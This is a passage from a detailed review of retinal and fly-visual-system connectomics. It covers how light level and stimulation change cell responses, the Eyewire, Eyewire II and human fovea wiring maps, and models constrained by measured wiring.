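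The switch probably depends on the amacrine cell's threshold for firing. In dim light, rod signals reach the cell only weakly, through AII cells and On cone bipolar cells. In brighter light, the cone bipolar cells also receive signals through their dendrites, and the two inputs together push the amacrine cell over its threshold. For example, if the threshold is 1 and the rod signal supplies 0.8, the amacrine cell stays silent, but an extra 0.3 from the dendrites makes it fire. A small increase in light can therefore produce a large change in inhibition. The reconstructions don't show the strength of the electrical coupling along this route or the state of the channels that set the threshold.

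Farrow and colleagues also tested human volunteers, who generally saw striped patterns better as the light increased. At one light level, they suddenly became much better at detecting thin stripes relative to broad ones. Medical Xpress' *Switching night vision on or off* (2013) reports that they could first tell red from blue at the same level, which requires cones. The match suggests that human vision has a similar switch, though it doesn't show that the same amacrine cell causes it.

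### Cells that gain or lose On and Off responses

The distinction between On and Off cells is one of the most reliable links between a retinal cell's anatomy and its function, but it also depends on the light level. In 2015 Alexandra Tikidji-Hamburyan, Thomas Münch and colleagues reported recordings from mouse and pig retinas at up to seven brightness levels, each ten times as bright as the last. Most ganglion cells responded consistently within each level, but their responses changed qualitatively whenever the level changed. Some Off cells, for example, began responding to brightening at one level and stopped at another. The University of Tübingen compared this to putting on sunglasses, which would change the retina's signals even though the scene stays the same.

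A few cells may have changed less than they seemed to. The team made most of its recordings with an electrode array, which records a cell's responses but not its shape, so some of the cells could have been On-Off cells with one response temporarily hidden. But the team also injected dye into several cells and found that some with branches in only one layer could still fire for both brightening and darkening. A second laboratory found similar changes, although the two groups disagreed about how common they were and which light levels produced the most. Tikidji-Hamburyan and colleagues also recorded from anaesthetised mice and found changes in the thalamus, which relays signals from the retina to the visual cortex, so the effect is not confined to isolated retinas.

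There is probably no single cause. Blocking GABA receptors prevented the change in response between two light levels in three cells and had no effect on it in another three. In 13 cells, it made normally stable responses change with the light level. Inhibition can therefore cause a change in one cell and hide a change in another. To predict either outcome from a map, a researcher would need to know how much transmitter the inhibitory cells release at each light level and how that inhibition compares with the excitation.

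### Reversing a cell's preferred direction

Even the starburst circuit, where wiring and function are closely linked, can reverse its output. Rivlin-Etzion, Wei and Feller (2012), in *Visual Stimulation Reverses the Directional Preference of Direction-Selective Retinal Ganglion Cells*, recorded mainly from mouse On-Off cells that a fluorescent protein had marked as preferring one direction. They measured each cell's preference with stripes drifting in 12 directions. They then showed the cell stripes moving in its preferred direction for 40 seconds and in its null direction for another 40, and measured its preference again.

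Of 24 cells, nine now preferred the opposite direction, nine no longer had a clear preference and six kept their original preference. Other stimuli had similar effects, as the table shows.

| Stimulus between the two tests | Cells | Reversed | No clear preference | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred, then null direction | 24 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Null direction only | 18 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Preferred direction, then at right angles to it | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
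| Flickering stripes that did not move | 12 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Grey screen | 11 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Some cells reversed their preference only after further stimulation, and by the last test 30 of 74 cells had reversed. The reversal lasted as long as the team kept recording, up to 23 minutes. Five of eight cells also had a reversed preference when the stimulation came before the recording began, so recording did not cause the reversal.

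The reversed cells still depended on inhibition, since blocking GABA receptors abolished their new preference. Before stimulation, motion in the null direction produced about four times as much inhibition as excitation. Afterwards, motion in the original preferred direction produced the stronger inhibition, about two and a half times the excitation. Part of each reversed cell's response also came later than before, which suggested that the stimulation had recruited another pathway.

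### What happened to the starburst cells

Vlasits, Bos and colleagues (2014), in *Visual Stimulation Switches the Polarity of Excitatory Input to Starburst Amacrine Cells*, looked for the cause in the starburst cells. They first confirmed that the circuit depends on these cells by giving them an artificial channel that a drug could open to make them less excitable. Most direction-selective cells lost their preference while the drug was present and regained much of their selectivity when it was washed out.

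They then recorded from On starburst cells before and after stimulation that reverses ganglion cells. Before stimulation, a spot of light excited the starburst cells when it appeared but not when it disappeared. Afterward, it excited many of them only when it disappeared. In the upper half of the retina, the average excitatory input when the spot appeared fell from 863 to 16 nanosiemens-milliseconds, and the input when it disappeared rose from about zero to 1,184. Off starburst cells gained an input when the light came on, but did not significantly lose their existing input.

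Comparing the upper and lower retina helped explain the change. Cones in the upper half of a mouse's retina respond mainly to green light, and those in the lower half respond mainly to ultraviolet, which the stimulus barely contained. The stimulus therefore drove mostly rods in the lower half, where On starburst cells lost much of their On input but gained almost no Off input. Vlasits and colleagues concluded that the strong light had removed the On response by saturating the rods, and that the new Off response came from cones.

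They propose that the cones' signal takes a detour through the rods. When light reaches the cones, horizontal cells send an opposing signal to the saturated rods, which respond as if the light had dimmed. The rod pathway then carries this inverted signal through the AII cells to the On cone bipolar cells. In mice that lack a protein found in many of the gap junctions on this route, the new Off response was only about a fifth of its usual size, and a drug that blocks gap junctions more generally eliminated it. These results support the proposed route, though such drugs can have other effects. A wiring diagram does not show the state of the photoreceptors, which determines the signal entering the rest of the circuit.

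Reversing the sign of a starburst cell's input could reverse a ganglion cell's preferred direction by delaying the inhibition it receives. When stripes pass a point four times a second, a cell that responds to the dark stripe instead of the light one responds half a cycle, or 125 milliseconds, later. Normally, inhibition reaches the ganglion cell at the same time as excitation during null motion and arrives late during preferred motion. Delaying only the inhibition by half a cycle swaps these two patterns. Vlasits and colleagues showed in a simulation that this delay could make the ganglion cell prefer its old null direction. They assumed that the ganglion cell's excitation kept its original timing, since some bipolar types contact starburst cells but not direction-selective ganglion cells.

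This explanation is plausible but incomplete, and nobody has shown that starburst cells supply the inhibition in reversed cells. *Dynamic Computations in the Retina*, a later summary from the Weizmann Institute of Science, reports that changes in the balance between centre and surround can underlie the reversal.

It is also uncertain whether the reversal happens in a living animal. The experimenters had separated the retina from the pigment epithelium, the tissue behind it that renews light-sensitive pigment, so rods could not recover normally from very bright light. Tikidji-Hamburyan, Reinhard and colleagues (2017) found in *Rods progressively escape saturation to drive visual responses in daylight conditions* that rods can gradually become responsive again in bright light. If rods recover this way in an intact eye, a long-lasting reversal is less likely there. The experiment still shows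 that the circuit can produce both preferences, even if an animal rarely uses the second.

### Different responses in neighbouring fields

The responses of On starburst cells also changed during the recordings for the Eyewire II map. Before preparing the retina for electron microscopy, Ströh and colleagues recorded calcium signals in five small fields, each 94 micrometres square, one after another. In the first field, the cells responded after a delay when the whole screen brightened. In the next three, the same stimulus increasingly suppressed them, and their responses to a moving bar came later and later. In the fifth field, the cells had largely recovered.

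The fields lay close together, and the stimuli for one spilled onto the others, so the later fields had already received a lot of light. The pause before the fifth recording was also longer. To see whether light adaptation could explain the pattern, Ströh and colleagues estimated each field's exposure with a formula in which the effect of past light fades with a time constant of 240 seconds, so that 37 per cent of the effect remains after four minutes of darkness and 14 per cent after eight. By this estimate, the fifth field had recovered more than the three before it.

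This fits the order of the responses, but Ströh and colleagues conclude only that adaptation may have contributed. They did not vary the pause deliberately, and the fifth field was also slightly nearer the edge of the area the stimuli had covered. A researcher who uses the dataset to link structure to function without knowing the order of the recordings might mistake two On starburst cells for different types, or search the map for a difference in wiring that does not exist.

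### Receptors, and transmitter that spreads

Even when a cell's behaviour stays the same, an anatomist can misread the map by assuming the wrong receptor. Bipolar cells normally excite their targets with glutamate. But *A sign inverted receptive field of inhibitory interneurons* describes an amacrine cell that branches among On cells and responds when light dims. On bipolar cells inhibit it through a receptor called mGluR8, and another amacrine cell excites it through gap junctions. Its branching depth and the synapses from On bipolar cells would both suggest an On response to someone who didn't know the receptor type.

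The effect of acetylcholine from starburst cells depends on how far the transmitter spreads. Sethuramanujam and colleagues found that it can act on ganglion cells that have no visible synapse at the release site. These cells can respond within milliseconds, unlike in the slow, general diffusion that neuroscientists often associate with signalling outside synapses. A researcher could still estimate these connections from a map by listing every ganglion cell dendrite within about a micrometre of a release site, but would then have to show which of those dendrites have the right receptors.

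### How far the wiring limits the changes

Defenders of mapping can reply that a wiring diagram limits how a circuit can change, and the direction reversal is good evidence for this. Rivlin-Etzion, Wei and Feller found that every cell with a clear preference after stimulation preferred roughly its original direction or the opposite one, even when the last stripes they had shown it moved at right angles to these. In the 2011 map, each ganglion cell's starburst inputs are arranged mainly along one axis, which may be why a cell's preference can reverse but not rotate. Rivlin-Etzion and colleagues conclude that a wiring diagram "constrains the possible computations" but does not predict which of them the circuit will perform.

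A map can also help experimenters choose what to test. Vlasits and colleagues considered several routes by which an Off signal could reach an On starburst cell, including direct input from Off bipolar cells and spillover of glutamate from those cells. The 2013 map made direct input unlikely, because it showed On starburst cells receiving input from On bipolar cells but not from Off ones. When the researchers silenced the On bipolar cells with a drug, the new Off response disappeared, so the signal must have come through the On pathway and not through spillover.

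Mapping has also led to discoveries about modulation. The review *Connectomes* describes a fruit fly study in which researchers mapped the synapses that other neurons make on the axons of 1,314 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. The map showed that a group of eight ascending neurons contacts the giant fibres, which trigger the fly's escape, and the researchers predicted that this group would modulate the response. They then found that the eight neurons use acetylcholine and that activating them makes the giant fibres easier to excite. The researchers used the map to identify the modulating cells before anyone knew what they did, but they needed experiments to establish the direction of the effect.

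Some of the missing variables can also be mapped. In *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) used gene activity in the nematode worm to work out which neurons could signal to one another outside synapses, through dopamine and similar chemicals. A comparable map of the retina would show which cells dopamine could affect, but not how much dopamine is present at a given moment.

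A wiring diagram can't reliably rule out a signal route if it misses some kinds of connection. Gap junctions carry signals in several of the retinal changes described here, but they are not visible in Eyewire II, so a route that seems absent from that map may exist electrically. Ströh and colleagues suggest looking for places where cell types already known to be coupled touch without any sign of a chemical synapse. These places could then be used to train a program to find likely gap junctions elsewhere in the volume.

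## 2018 to 2026: Larger maps and maps paired with recordings

The same wiring can produce different responses, so a map is easier to interpret when someone has recorded from its cells. Briggman and colleagues had recorded from hundreds of cells in e2198 before imaging the block, but in 2011 they published the responses of only 25 ganglion cells. In *Digital Museum of Retinal Ganglion Cells with Dense Anatomy and Physiology* (2018), Bae, Mu and colleagues reconstructed 396 ganglion cells from the same block, and 326 of them had usable calcium signals. Volunteers from the Eyewire game did much of the tracing, and Eyewire counts 29,276 of them as coauthors. The "museum" is a website that shows each cell in three dimensions beside graphs of its responses.

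### Types from shape and spacing

Bae and colleagues sorted the cells without using their light responses. They excluded 11 cells that were badly cut off by the edges of the block and four with odd shapes, which left 381. They then built a decision tree, in which each step splits a group of cells by a single measurement. Most measurements describe the depth of a cell's dendrites in the inner plexiform layer. Others include the size of the cell body and how often the dendrites branch.

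For the first splits, the team looked for depths that few cells straddle. The best dividing line for bipolar axons lay 47 per cent of the way through the layer. This is also the border between Off and On bipolar types, so anatomy alone was enough to find a boundary that physiologists use. Ganglion cells often straddle that line, and they divided better at the two sheets of starburst dendrites. Apart from the direction-selective cells, most branched mainly between the sheets ("central" cells) or outside them ("marginal" cells).

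The tree produced 47 clusters, and the team needed a way to tell which were real types. Anatomists often check whether the dendritic trees of a proposed type cover the retina like tiles, with little overlap. Most of the clusters would have failed this test, because the dendritic trees of two or three cells from one cluster typically overlapped at any given point. Bae and colleagues proposed that the total density of a type's dendrites stays even across the retina. For example, if each dendritic tree thins steadily from a density of 1 at its centre to 0 at its rim, two neighbours might contribute 0.7 and 0.3 where they overlap, so the total is still 1.

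To test this, they divided the middle of the block into squares 40 micrometres wide and measured how much the density of each cluster's dendrites varied between squares. They then shuffled the cells' positions 10,000 times. A cluster passed if its real arrangement was more even than 99 per cent of the shuffled ones, and 24 clusters passed. A mixture of two types could also pass, because two even coverings combined are still even, so the team checked that the dendrites' overlap was not abnormally high.

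Many of the clusters probably failed only because they had too few cells. One of the four On-Off direction-selective types had only six cells in the block and narrowly missed the threshold. Adding the clusters that matched well-established types brought the team's total to at least 35 types, which accounted for 84 per cent of the cells. Six of these types appeared to be new.

The total is close to that found by the physiologists Baden, Berens and colleagues, who had grouped more than 11,000 recorded mouse cells by their responses and identified more than 30 kinds of output. But similar totals do not show that the anatomical and physiological lists contain the same types. Goetz and colleagues (2022), in *Unified classification of mouse retinal ganglion cells*, compared the lists more directly by aligning recordings from 1,859 ganglion cells with the 381 reconstructed cells and with gene activity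 in 35,699 other cells. They distinguished 42 types, which make up 89 per cent of mouse ganglion cells. Types that were similar by one of these measures were only sometimes similar by another.

### Which responses followed branch depth

According to an older rule, marginal ganglion cells give sustained responses and central ones give transient responses. Bae and colleagues tested this with the 2011 recordings of responses to a moving bar. For each cell, they averaged the responses over all directions and measured how much of the peak remained 0.8 seconds after the bar's edge arrived.

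The rule held only in part. Marginal cells on the inner side, nearest the ganglion cell bodies, were significantly more sustained than the rest, but the other groups did not differ significantly from one another. Responses also varied widely within a layer. In the outer marginal group, for example, type 2o had the briefest response to darkening and the sustained Off alpha cell had the longest. A bar takes longer to leave a large dendritic tree, which could make large cells seem more sustained than they are, but correcting for this changed the results little.

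This result also matters for the proposed starburst wiring, because Greene and colleagues had relied on a similar rule to infer the timing of On bipolar cells. Bae and colleagues cite later recordings in which the rule holds for bipolar cells if one compares On types only with other On types, and Off types only with other Off types. Even then there are exceptions, such as type 9, which branches in the inner marginal layer but is much more transient than its neighbours there.

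Depth predicted preferred direction even less reliably. The four On-Off direction-selective types branch at almost the same depths, and the small average differences were too unreliable to classify single cells. The team separated them by their contacts with starburst cells. For each ganglion cell, they grouped the starburst dendrites running among its branches by which of eight directions they pointed in, then calculated the fraction of each group's surface that touched the cell. This measure included incidental contacts, which weakened the bias that Briggman and colleagues had found, but the cells still separated clearly into four groups. It also distinguished three types of On direction-selective cell that no other anatomical measure the team tried could separate.

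Some cell types responded alike. Several branch at the same depth as the large alpha cells and respond to the moving bar in much the same way, but have smaller cell bodies. A moving bar is a simple stimulus, though, and a richer set of stimuli might have separated these types.

The recordings also helped with two questions from the 2013 map. Helmstaedter and colleagues had found two candidates for the W3 cell, and Bae and colleagues favoured the one that responded to both edges of the bar in every direction, as W3 should. Helmstaedter and colleagues had also predicted that gc31-56 is sensitive to motion. Bae and colleagues matched it to a cell called F-miniOn, which other researchers had identified by its gene activity and found to be weakly direction-selective.

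The prediction therefore seems to have been right, but possibly for the wrong reason. Helmstaedter and colleagues had based it on contact with starburst cells, but a related type, F-miniOff, has a similar weak preference even though it branches mostly outside the starburst layers.

### A map of the human fovea

Kim, Packer and colleagues released a map of the human fovea as a preprint in 2025. The retina came from a 52-year-old organ donor, whose eyes were removed by surgeons at the time of death and then placed in fixative. Nobody recorded its light responses. Cones at the centre of the fovea have axons about 300 micrometres long, which carry their signals sideways to the rest of the circuit, so the team centred the block half a millimetre from the middle of the fovea. The block was 180 micrometres wide and about 150 micrometres deep. It spanned the retina from the cone terminals to the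 ganglion cells, which let the team follow a signal across both synaptic layers.

The preprint lists 3,008 cells, about 600 of them glia, and about 368,000 synapses. The journal version, *Approaching a connectome of the human foveal retina* (2026), divides the neurons into 51 types and calls the map a working draft. The University of Washington's *Map reveals wiring in the human eye for best vision* describes the map as the first complete census and connectivity matrix of any structure in the human central nervous system. "Complete" is too strong for the connections, because proofreading continues and the program still marks many false synapses in amacrine cells.

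The clearest result is that three groups made up 95.8 per cent of the 599 ganglion cells, which send signals to the brain. There were 536 midget cells, which carry the finest detail, 26 parasol cells and 12 small bistratified cells. The journal version reports 13 ganglion cell types in all, compared with about 20 in the peripheral retina and more than 40 in mice.

A count from a small block could be misleading, because ganglion cells with bodies outside the block might still send dendrites into it. To check this, Kim, Packer and colleagues traced the excitatory connections from three cones sensitive to long or medium wavelengths to all their bipolar cells, and then to every ganglion cell those bipolar cells contacted. Midget and parasol cells received 92.1 per cent of the synapses, and unidentified fragments received only about 0.5 per cent. Cells missing from the count are therefore unlikely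 to change the result much in this part of the fovea. Neither the cell count nor the share of synapses shows how much each pathway contributes to vision, since a rare cell type can still carry important information.

AII cells were the most common amacrine cells, making up about a quarter of the total. They are best known for carrying rod signals, but the block contained 313 cone terminals and only 24 rod terminals, and its AII cells received synapses from several types of cone bipolar cell, including midget ones. The team suggests that AII cells in the fovea mainly serve daylight vision, by carrying inhibition from the On pathway to the Off pathway. This inference is reasonable because earlier work had proposed a daytime role for AII cells elsewhere, but the map does not show how strongly they inhibit the Off pathway in bright light.

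### What the fovea map implies about colour

Human colour vision starts by comparing signals from cones sensitive to short (S), medium (M) and long (L) wavelengths. Midget cells are thought to carry the red-green comparison between L and M cones, while small bistratified cells are thought to carry the blue-yellow one. Experiments on perception suggest that the red-green channel also has a small input from S cones. The source of this input is uncertain, and recordings from macaques have implicated both the retina and the visual cortex.

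Kim, Packer and colleagues found two places where S-cone signals could enter, the contacts between cone terminals and a type of horizontal cell called H1. Gap junctions at the contacts can pass current between cones. In other primates, S cones make few or no such contacts with L and M cones, but in the human block each S cone averaged about five, compared with about seven cone contacts for an L or M cone. H1 cells largely or completely avoid S cones in macaques and marmosets, but in the human block they accounted for 43 per cent of an S cone's connections with horizontal cells. Because H1 cells outnumber the other type, H2, by 22 to one, a single H1 cell still receives much less input from S cones than a single H2 cell.

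H1 cells help produce the surround of the midget pathway, so if they carry even a weak S-cone signal, they could add it to the red-green comparison. The team presents this as a prediction, which is all the anatomy supports. The anatomy does not show how much current crosses the cone contacts, or whether the S-cone signal in an H1 cell is large enough to affect a ganglion cell. *Comparative connectomics reveals noncanonical wiring for color vision in human foveal retina* (Kim, Packer and Pollreisz, 2023), an earlier comparison of primate foveas, also concluded that human colour wiring departs from the standard pattern.

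The team had no recordings, so it had to use other retinas to infer what most of the cells do. That inference is fairly safe for midget and small bistratified ganglion cells, whose circuits closely match those of monkeys, but much less safe for the colour connections, because the main finding is that they differ from the macaque's. The prediction about H1 cells would be wrong if light that excites only S cones produced no response in H1 cells from a living human fovea. Physiologists can now record from donated human retinas, as Yao Xue and colleagues have done with bipolar cells.

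The journal version also supports the broader hypothesis that the human fovea has lost many feature detectors in a tradeoff for precision. The small number of types fits this hypothesis, but nobody knows what the 25 remaining large ganglion cells in the block respond to, so some may be feature detectors. Yeon Jin Kim, the first author, told the University of Washington that the map "lets us start testing competing ideas about how those circuits compute".

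### Eyewire II

Eyewire II covers almost a square millimetre of mouse retina, and Ströh and colleagues expect it to contain about 100,000 neurons. By June 2026 the project had proofread more than 25,000 of them, including over 4,000 ganglion cells, or about 90 per cent of those expected. It had proofread only 29 per cent of the amacrine cells and 16 per cent of the bipolar cells. Because ganglion cells need the most correction, the team estimates that about 35 per cent of the total work is done.

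The team found most of the bipolar cells by looking for their ribbons, before proofreading the cells. A program trained on about 5,800 hand-marked examples detected some 6.5 million ribbons. Any reconstructed object with more than 35 ribbons in the inner plexiform layer was probably a bipolar cell, and after discarding damaged or incomplete pieces the team had about 42,000 candidates. They grouped these by the depth and shape of their axons and recovered all 15 known types, which covered 95 per cent of the candidates.

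This is good evidence that shape can identify the known types, but weaker evidence that there are only 15. The method merged similar clusters. Experts then used the mosaics to remove cells that sat too close to others of their type, so the regular spacing of the final groups is not a fully independent check. Types 8 and 9 were especially hard to separate because they differ mainly in which cones they contact, and most of their dendrites lie outside the part of the retina imaged so far.

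The recordings cover 224 ganglion cells and 153 amacrine cells whose bodies lie among them. The team showed the retina moving bars, a screen that flickered at varying speeds and contrasts, and films of natural scenes in colours visible to mice. These stimuli are much more varied than those for e2198, but fewer ganglion cells have recordings. If the 224 cells were spread evenly over 42 types, there would be about five per type, and the team has even fewer examples of the largest types.

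Some types, such as the sustained On alpha cell, responded consistently. Others varied, including a small type that Ströh and colleagues call UHD, which is strongly suppressed by its surround. The team centred each stimulus on the recorded field rather than on each cell, so the same bar could stimulate the surrounds of two UHD cells by different amounts. A difference in response therefore need not reflect a difference in wiring, as with the starburst cells whose responses drifted between fields.

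Gonschorek, Oesterle and colleagues published a larger set of recordings in August 2026, two months after the Eyewire II preprint, in *A large-scale dataset of functional mouse ganglion cell layer responses*. It contains responses from about 80,000 cells, according to Ströh and colleagues. Researchers could use it to find how a cell type typically responds when Eyewire II has few recorded examples of that type. It cannot show how a particular mapped cell responded, and matching the wrong types would assign the wrong function to the wiring.

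### From 9,250 actions to 55

Ströh and colleagues estimate that each ganglion cell in the first Eyewire took about 9,250 proofreading actions. In Eyewire II the average was 55 edits, about 170 times fewer.

The main reason is that the computer now joins most of the fragments. In the original game, players had to assemble each neuron from small pieces. The new program produces nearly complete cells, so a proofreader mostly adds missing branches and separates merged cells. Sharper images do not explain the improvement, because the program worked with pixels 16 nanometres wide, about the same as in e2198.

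The program also needed little new training data from the retina. Its developers first trained it on hand-labelled images of mouse visual cortex and then adjusted it with small labelled volumes. Kim, Packer and colleagues did the same for the fovea, using 1,368 cubic micrometres of labelled cortex and 39 of fovea. Both teams also trained their programs to split off mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing structures, as separate objects. This makes the programs less likely to merge two neurons, but it causes more breaks within a neuron.

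The factor of 170 probably overstates the saving in skilled labour. An action in the old game and an edit in the new system are different units, and the old total included work that several players did in parallel. Time is easier to compare. The median ganglion cell in Eyewire II took 39 minutes, and the median bipolar cell took two minutes. For the 2013 map, students spent an average of about 21 hours on each neuron.

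### What Eyewire II still lacks

Eyewire II is not yet a wiring diagram. The ribbon detector marks where bipolar cells release transmitter, but the team cannot yet automatically identify the cells that receive it. Automatic detection of conventional synapses, which amacrine cells use, is also unfinished.

For now, detailed circuits come from places where people have marked the synapses by hand. Ströh and colleagues examined the connections of nine rod bipolar cells in one column 14 by 20 micrometres across. These cells sent most of their mapped output to A17 amacrine cells, which also supplied most of their inhibition. The rod bipolar cells also received synapses from NOS-1 cells and made a few synapses onto them. Park and colleagues had identified NOS-1 cells as the likely source of the AII cell's surround.

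The outer retina is mostly missing too. The imaged sections reach the outer plexiform layer only in small patches, so few horizontal cells or bipolar dendrites are available. The team plans to image more of this layer, but further imaging at the same resolution will not reveal the gap junctions.

### What a larger volume can fix

The datasets differ in more than size, as the table shows.

| Dataset | Area of retina (mm²) | Ganglion cells reconstructed | Ganglion cells with light responses | Synapses visible |
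|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2006, mouse | 0.009 | 47 | 0 | No |
| e2198, mouse | 0.1 | 396 | 326 | No |
| Fovea, human | 0.03 | 599 | 0 | Yes |
| Eyewire II, mouse | about 1 | more than 4,000 | 224 | Yes |

The 2013 map distinguished only 12 types of ganglion cell because its sample contained so few ganglion cells. It had at most one example of many rarer types, which is too few to reveal a pattern. Bae and colleagues could match five of the 12 types to single clusters in e2198. The other seven were ambiguous, and one of them, gc30-63, contained all four On-Off direction-selective types.

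A larger block also helps researchers trace long branches. Most of the inhibitory inputs that Park and colleagues followed back from AII cells led to axons that left their block, and many such axons should now be traceable much farther. But even a block covering a square millimetre cuts off the largest amacrine cells, which may include the cell that Farrow and colleagues proposed as the source of the PV1 cell's surround.

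The fovea map has 19 amacrine types, whereas gene activity in the human retina suggests 73. It is less clear whether the map's small size explains this gap. Large amacrine cells extend well beyond a block 180 micrometres wide, and their fragments are hard to classify. But some of the missing types may be absent from the fovea, or may differ from other types in their genes but not in their shape.

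Other failures had nothing to do with the size of the map. The stain used for the 2013 map hid the ribbons that would have identified BC1B as a bipolar cell. In Eyewire II, the search for ribbons found BC1B along with the other bipolar types. Kim, Packer and colleagues found 20 similar cells, with amacrine-like shapes and many ribbons, in a block of human fovea with only about a quarter of the area of e2198.

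Identifying gap junctions requires finer images, which make large volumes harder to produce. Imaging Eyewire II at RC1's pixel size would have required about 13 times as many pixels per section. Sigulinsky and colleagues argue that smaller volumes aimed at particular circuits are still worth making, especially when someone has recorded from the cells first. Even a map of every gap junction and synapse would not have shown that VG3 cells excite W3 cells.

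Each dataset in the table also comes from one individual. Mapping more tissue from the same animal improves the statistics on its cells but doesn't show how much wiring varies between animals. This limitation matters most for the human map, which Kim, Packer and colleagues used to compare one man's fovea with monkey foveas. Some of the differences they found could be unique to him, although other anatomists had already reported contacts between S cones and other cones in human retinas.

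## Models that start from the wiring

Anyone who simulates a circuit has to choose a value for every property that affects the result, including those that a wiring map leaves out. Modellers usually fit the missing values, adjusting them until the simulation matches recordings or performs a task that they believe the real circuit performs. The most complete attempt to do this with a measured wiring diagram is in the fruit fly. Modellers of the retina have mostly built their models from recordings and then checked them against the maps.

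### What the equation needs

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, use a standard rate equation that describes each neuron by a single voltage. For neuron *i* it reads:

*τ*ᵢ d*V*ᵢ/d*t* = −*V*ᵢ + *R*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *f*(*V*ⱼ)

The voltage *V*ᵢ drifts towards a target, which is the sum of the cell's resting level *R*ᵢ, any direct effect of light *e*ᵢ and the signals from all the other cells *j*. The time constant *τ*ᵢ sets how quickly it gets there. The function *f* converts the voltage of a sending cell into transmitter release. It is zero when the voltage is negative and equals the voltage otherwise. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is the effect of cell *j* on cell *i*, and it is the product of three factors:

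*w*ᵢⱼ = *α* × *σ* × *N*ᵢⱼ

| Term | Meaning | Where the fly model gets it |
|---|---|---|
| *N*ᵢⱼ | Number of synapses from *j* to *i* | Wiring map |
| *σ* | Sign: +1 excites, −1 inhibits | Data on transmitters and receptors |
| *α* | Strength of one synapse (the gain) | Fitting |
| *τ*ᵢ | Time constant | Fitting |
| *R*ᵢ | Resting level, which also sets the threshold | Fitting |

The map supplies only *N*, including the zeros for pairs of cells with no synapses, which remove most of the possible terms from the sum. *N* is itself only a rough guide to the strength of a connection. In the model, ten synapses between two cells have exactly twice the effect of five between other cells of the same two types. An exceptionally large synapse, like the one Friedrichsen and colleagues found on a suppressed-by-contrast cell, would not fit this rule. For the older retinal maps, a modeller would have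 to estimate *N* from contact area.

In the fly, as in the retina, the sign of a synapse depends on the receptor as well as the transmitter. Lappalainen and colleagues treated glutamate as inhibitory. One type of fly photoreceptor probably releases both acetylcholine and histamine, so they made its output inhibitory onto cells with a histamine receptor and excitatory onto other cells.

The equation also leaves out gap junctions, neuromodulators and the shape of the cell. A single voltage is a fair approximation for many small fly neurons, but it would be a poor one for a starburst cell, whose dendrites respond most strongly to different directions of motion. Lappalainen and colleagues had the same problem with a giant fly neuron called CT1, so they split it into many compartments.

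### Same wiring, opposite preference

A small circuit shows how much the unmapped terms can matter. A left and a right input cell lie 50 micrometres apart and make equal numbers of synapses on a detector. A bar 50 micrometres wide moves past at half a millimetre per second. It covers each input for 100 milliseconds and reaches the second just as it leaves the first. While the bar covers an input, *e* is 1 and the cell's voltage rises from 0 towards 1, then falls back after the bar leaves.

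Each input has a total weight of 1, and the detector follows the sum of the inputs without delay. An input with a time constant of 10 milliseconds reaches almost 1 and then fades almost at once. One with a time constant of 100 milliseconds reaches only 0.63, but 0.23 remains 100 milliseconds after the bar has gone.

Suppose the left input is the slow one. When the bar moves right, the slow signal is still fading as the fast one rises, and their sum peaks at 1.42. When the bar moves left, the fast signal disappears before the slow one has grown, and the sum never exceeds 1.00. A detector with a resting level of −1.2 releases transmitter only when the sum exceeds 1.2, so it responds only to rightward motion. Swapping the two time constants makes it respond only to leftward motion.

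| Left input | Right input | Peak sum, bar moving right | Peak sum, bar moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, excitatory | Fast, excitatory | 1.42 | 1.00 |
| Fast, excitatory | Slow, excitatory | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| Fast, excitatory | Fast, excitatory | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slow, inhibitory | Fast, excitatory | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Every row has the same cells, positions and synapse counts. In the last row the slow input inhibits the detector, much as in Barlow and Levick's veto, which reverses the preferred direction although the time constants are unchanged. The resting level matters too. With both inputs excitatory and one slow, a detector resting at −1.5 would respond to neither direction, and one resting at 0 would respond to both.

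### Training a map of the fly's visual system

Lappalainen and colleagues tried to recover these missing numbers for the fly's optic lobe, which handles much of the visual processing that the retina does in mammals. They combined partial reconstructions into a wiring diagram of 64 cell types and repeated it across 721 columns, one for each facet of the model eye. The resulting network had 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

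They kept the number of unknowns small by assuming that all cells of a type are alike. Each type has one time constant and one resting level, and each connected pair of types has one synaptic strength, which gives 734 free parameters. Without the wiring map, the model would have 384,605 parameters, even with the same assumption about cell types and with connections limited to nearby columns. Knowing which types connect reduces that to about 55,000, and also knowing the synapse counts reduces it to 734.

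The team set the 734 parameters by training the network to estimate how each part of a scene was moving in clips from *Sintel*, an animated film. A second, smaller network converted the neurons' activity into the estimate. It received only the activity at a single moment, so it could not detect motion by comparing frames. That comparison had to happen in the simulated fly neurons. The team used no recordings from neurons in the training.

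They trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten that performed the task best with 26 published studies. The median prediction was correct for all 32 cell types known to be excited more by either brightening or darkening. The models also identified the fly's two main classes of motion detector, T4 and T5, and predicted that T4 responds to moving bright edges and T5 to dark ones. They correctly predicted that the cells providing input to these detectors have no direction preference. The models got some details wrong, such as how Tm4, one of T5's inputs, responds to a brief flash.

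Nineteen cell types received inputs arranged asymmetrically across several columns, which motion detection requires, but the models predicted a direction preference in only 12 of them, so asymmetric wiring alone did not determine the predictions. Nobody had tested several of these 12 types for motion responses, so experiments could prove the models wrong.

### Which measurements mattered

The paper's abstract slightly overstates the map's contribution when it says that the model needs no experimental measurements other than those of connectivity. Most of the connections' signs came from gene-activity data, and a few were guesses. Lappalainen and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and retrained the model, and its predictions about brightening and darkening remained accurate only when it had the correct signs.

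When they instead kept the full wiring and the signs but chose the other parameters at random, the model still predicted those preferences well, but it predicted direction selectivity poorly without training. This fits the equation, because whether light excites or inhibits a cell depends largely on the signs along the path from the photoreceptors, whereas direction selectivity also depends on timing.

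Finer anatomical detail also improved the predictions. Models built only from which cell types connect, and not which individual cells, predicted poorly. Models that included the individual connections but not the synapse counts correctly predicted which cells are direction-selective, but often got the preferred direction wrong.

Some of the fully constrained models also predicted the wrong direction preference. T4c cells are the T4 cells that prefer upward motion, but the 50 models fell into three groups. T4c cells preferred upward motion in the first group, preferred downward motion in the second, and had no preference in the third. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively, so the correct group's error was less than half a per cent lower than the second group's.

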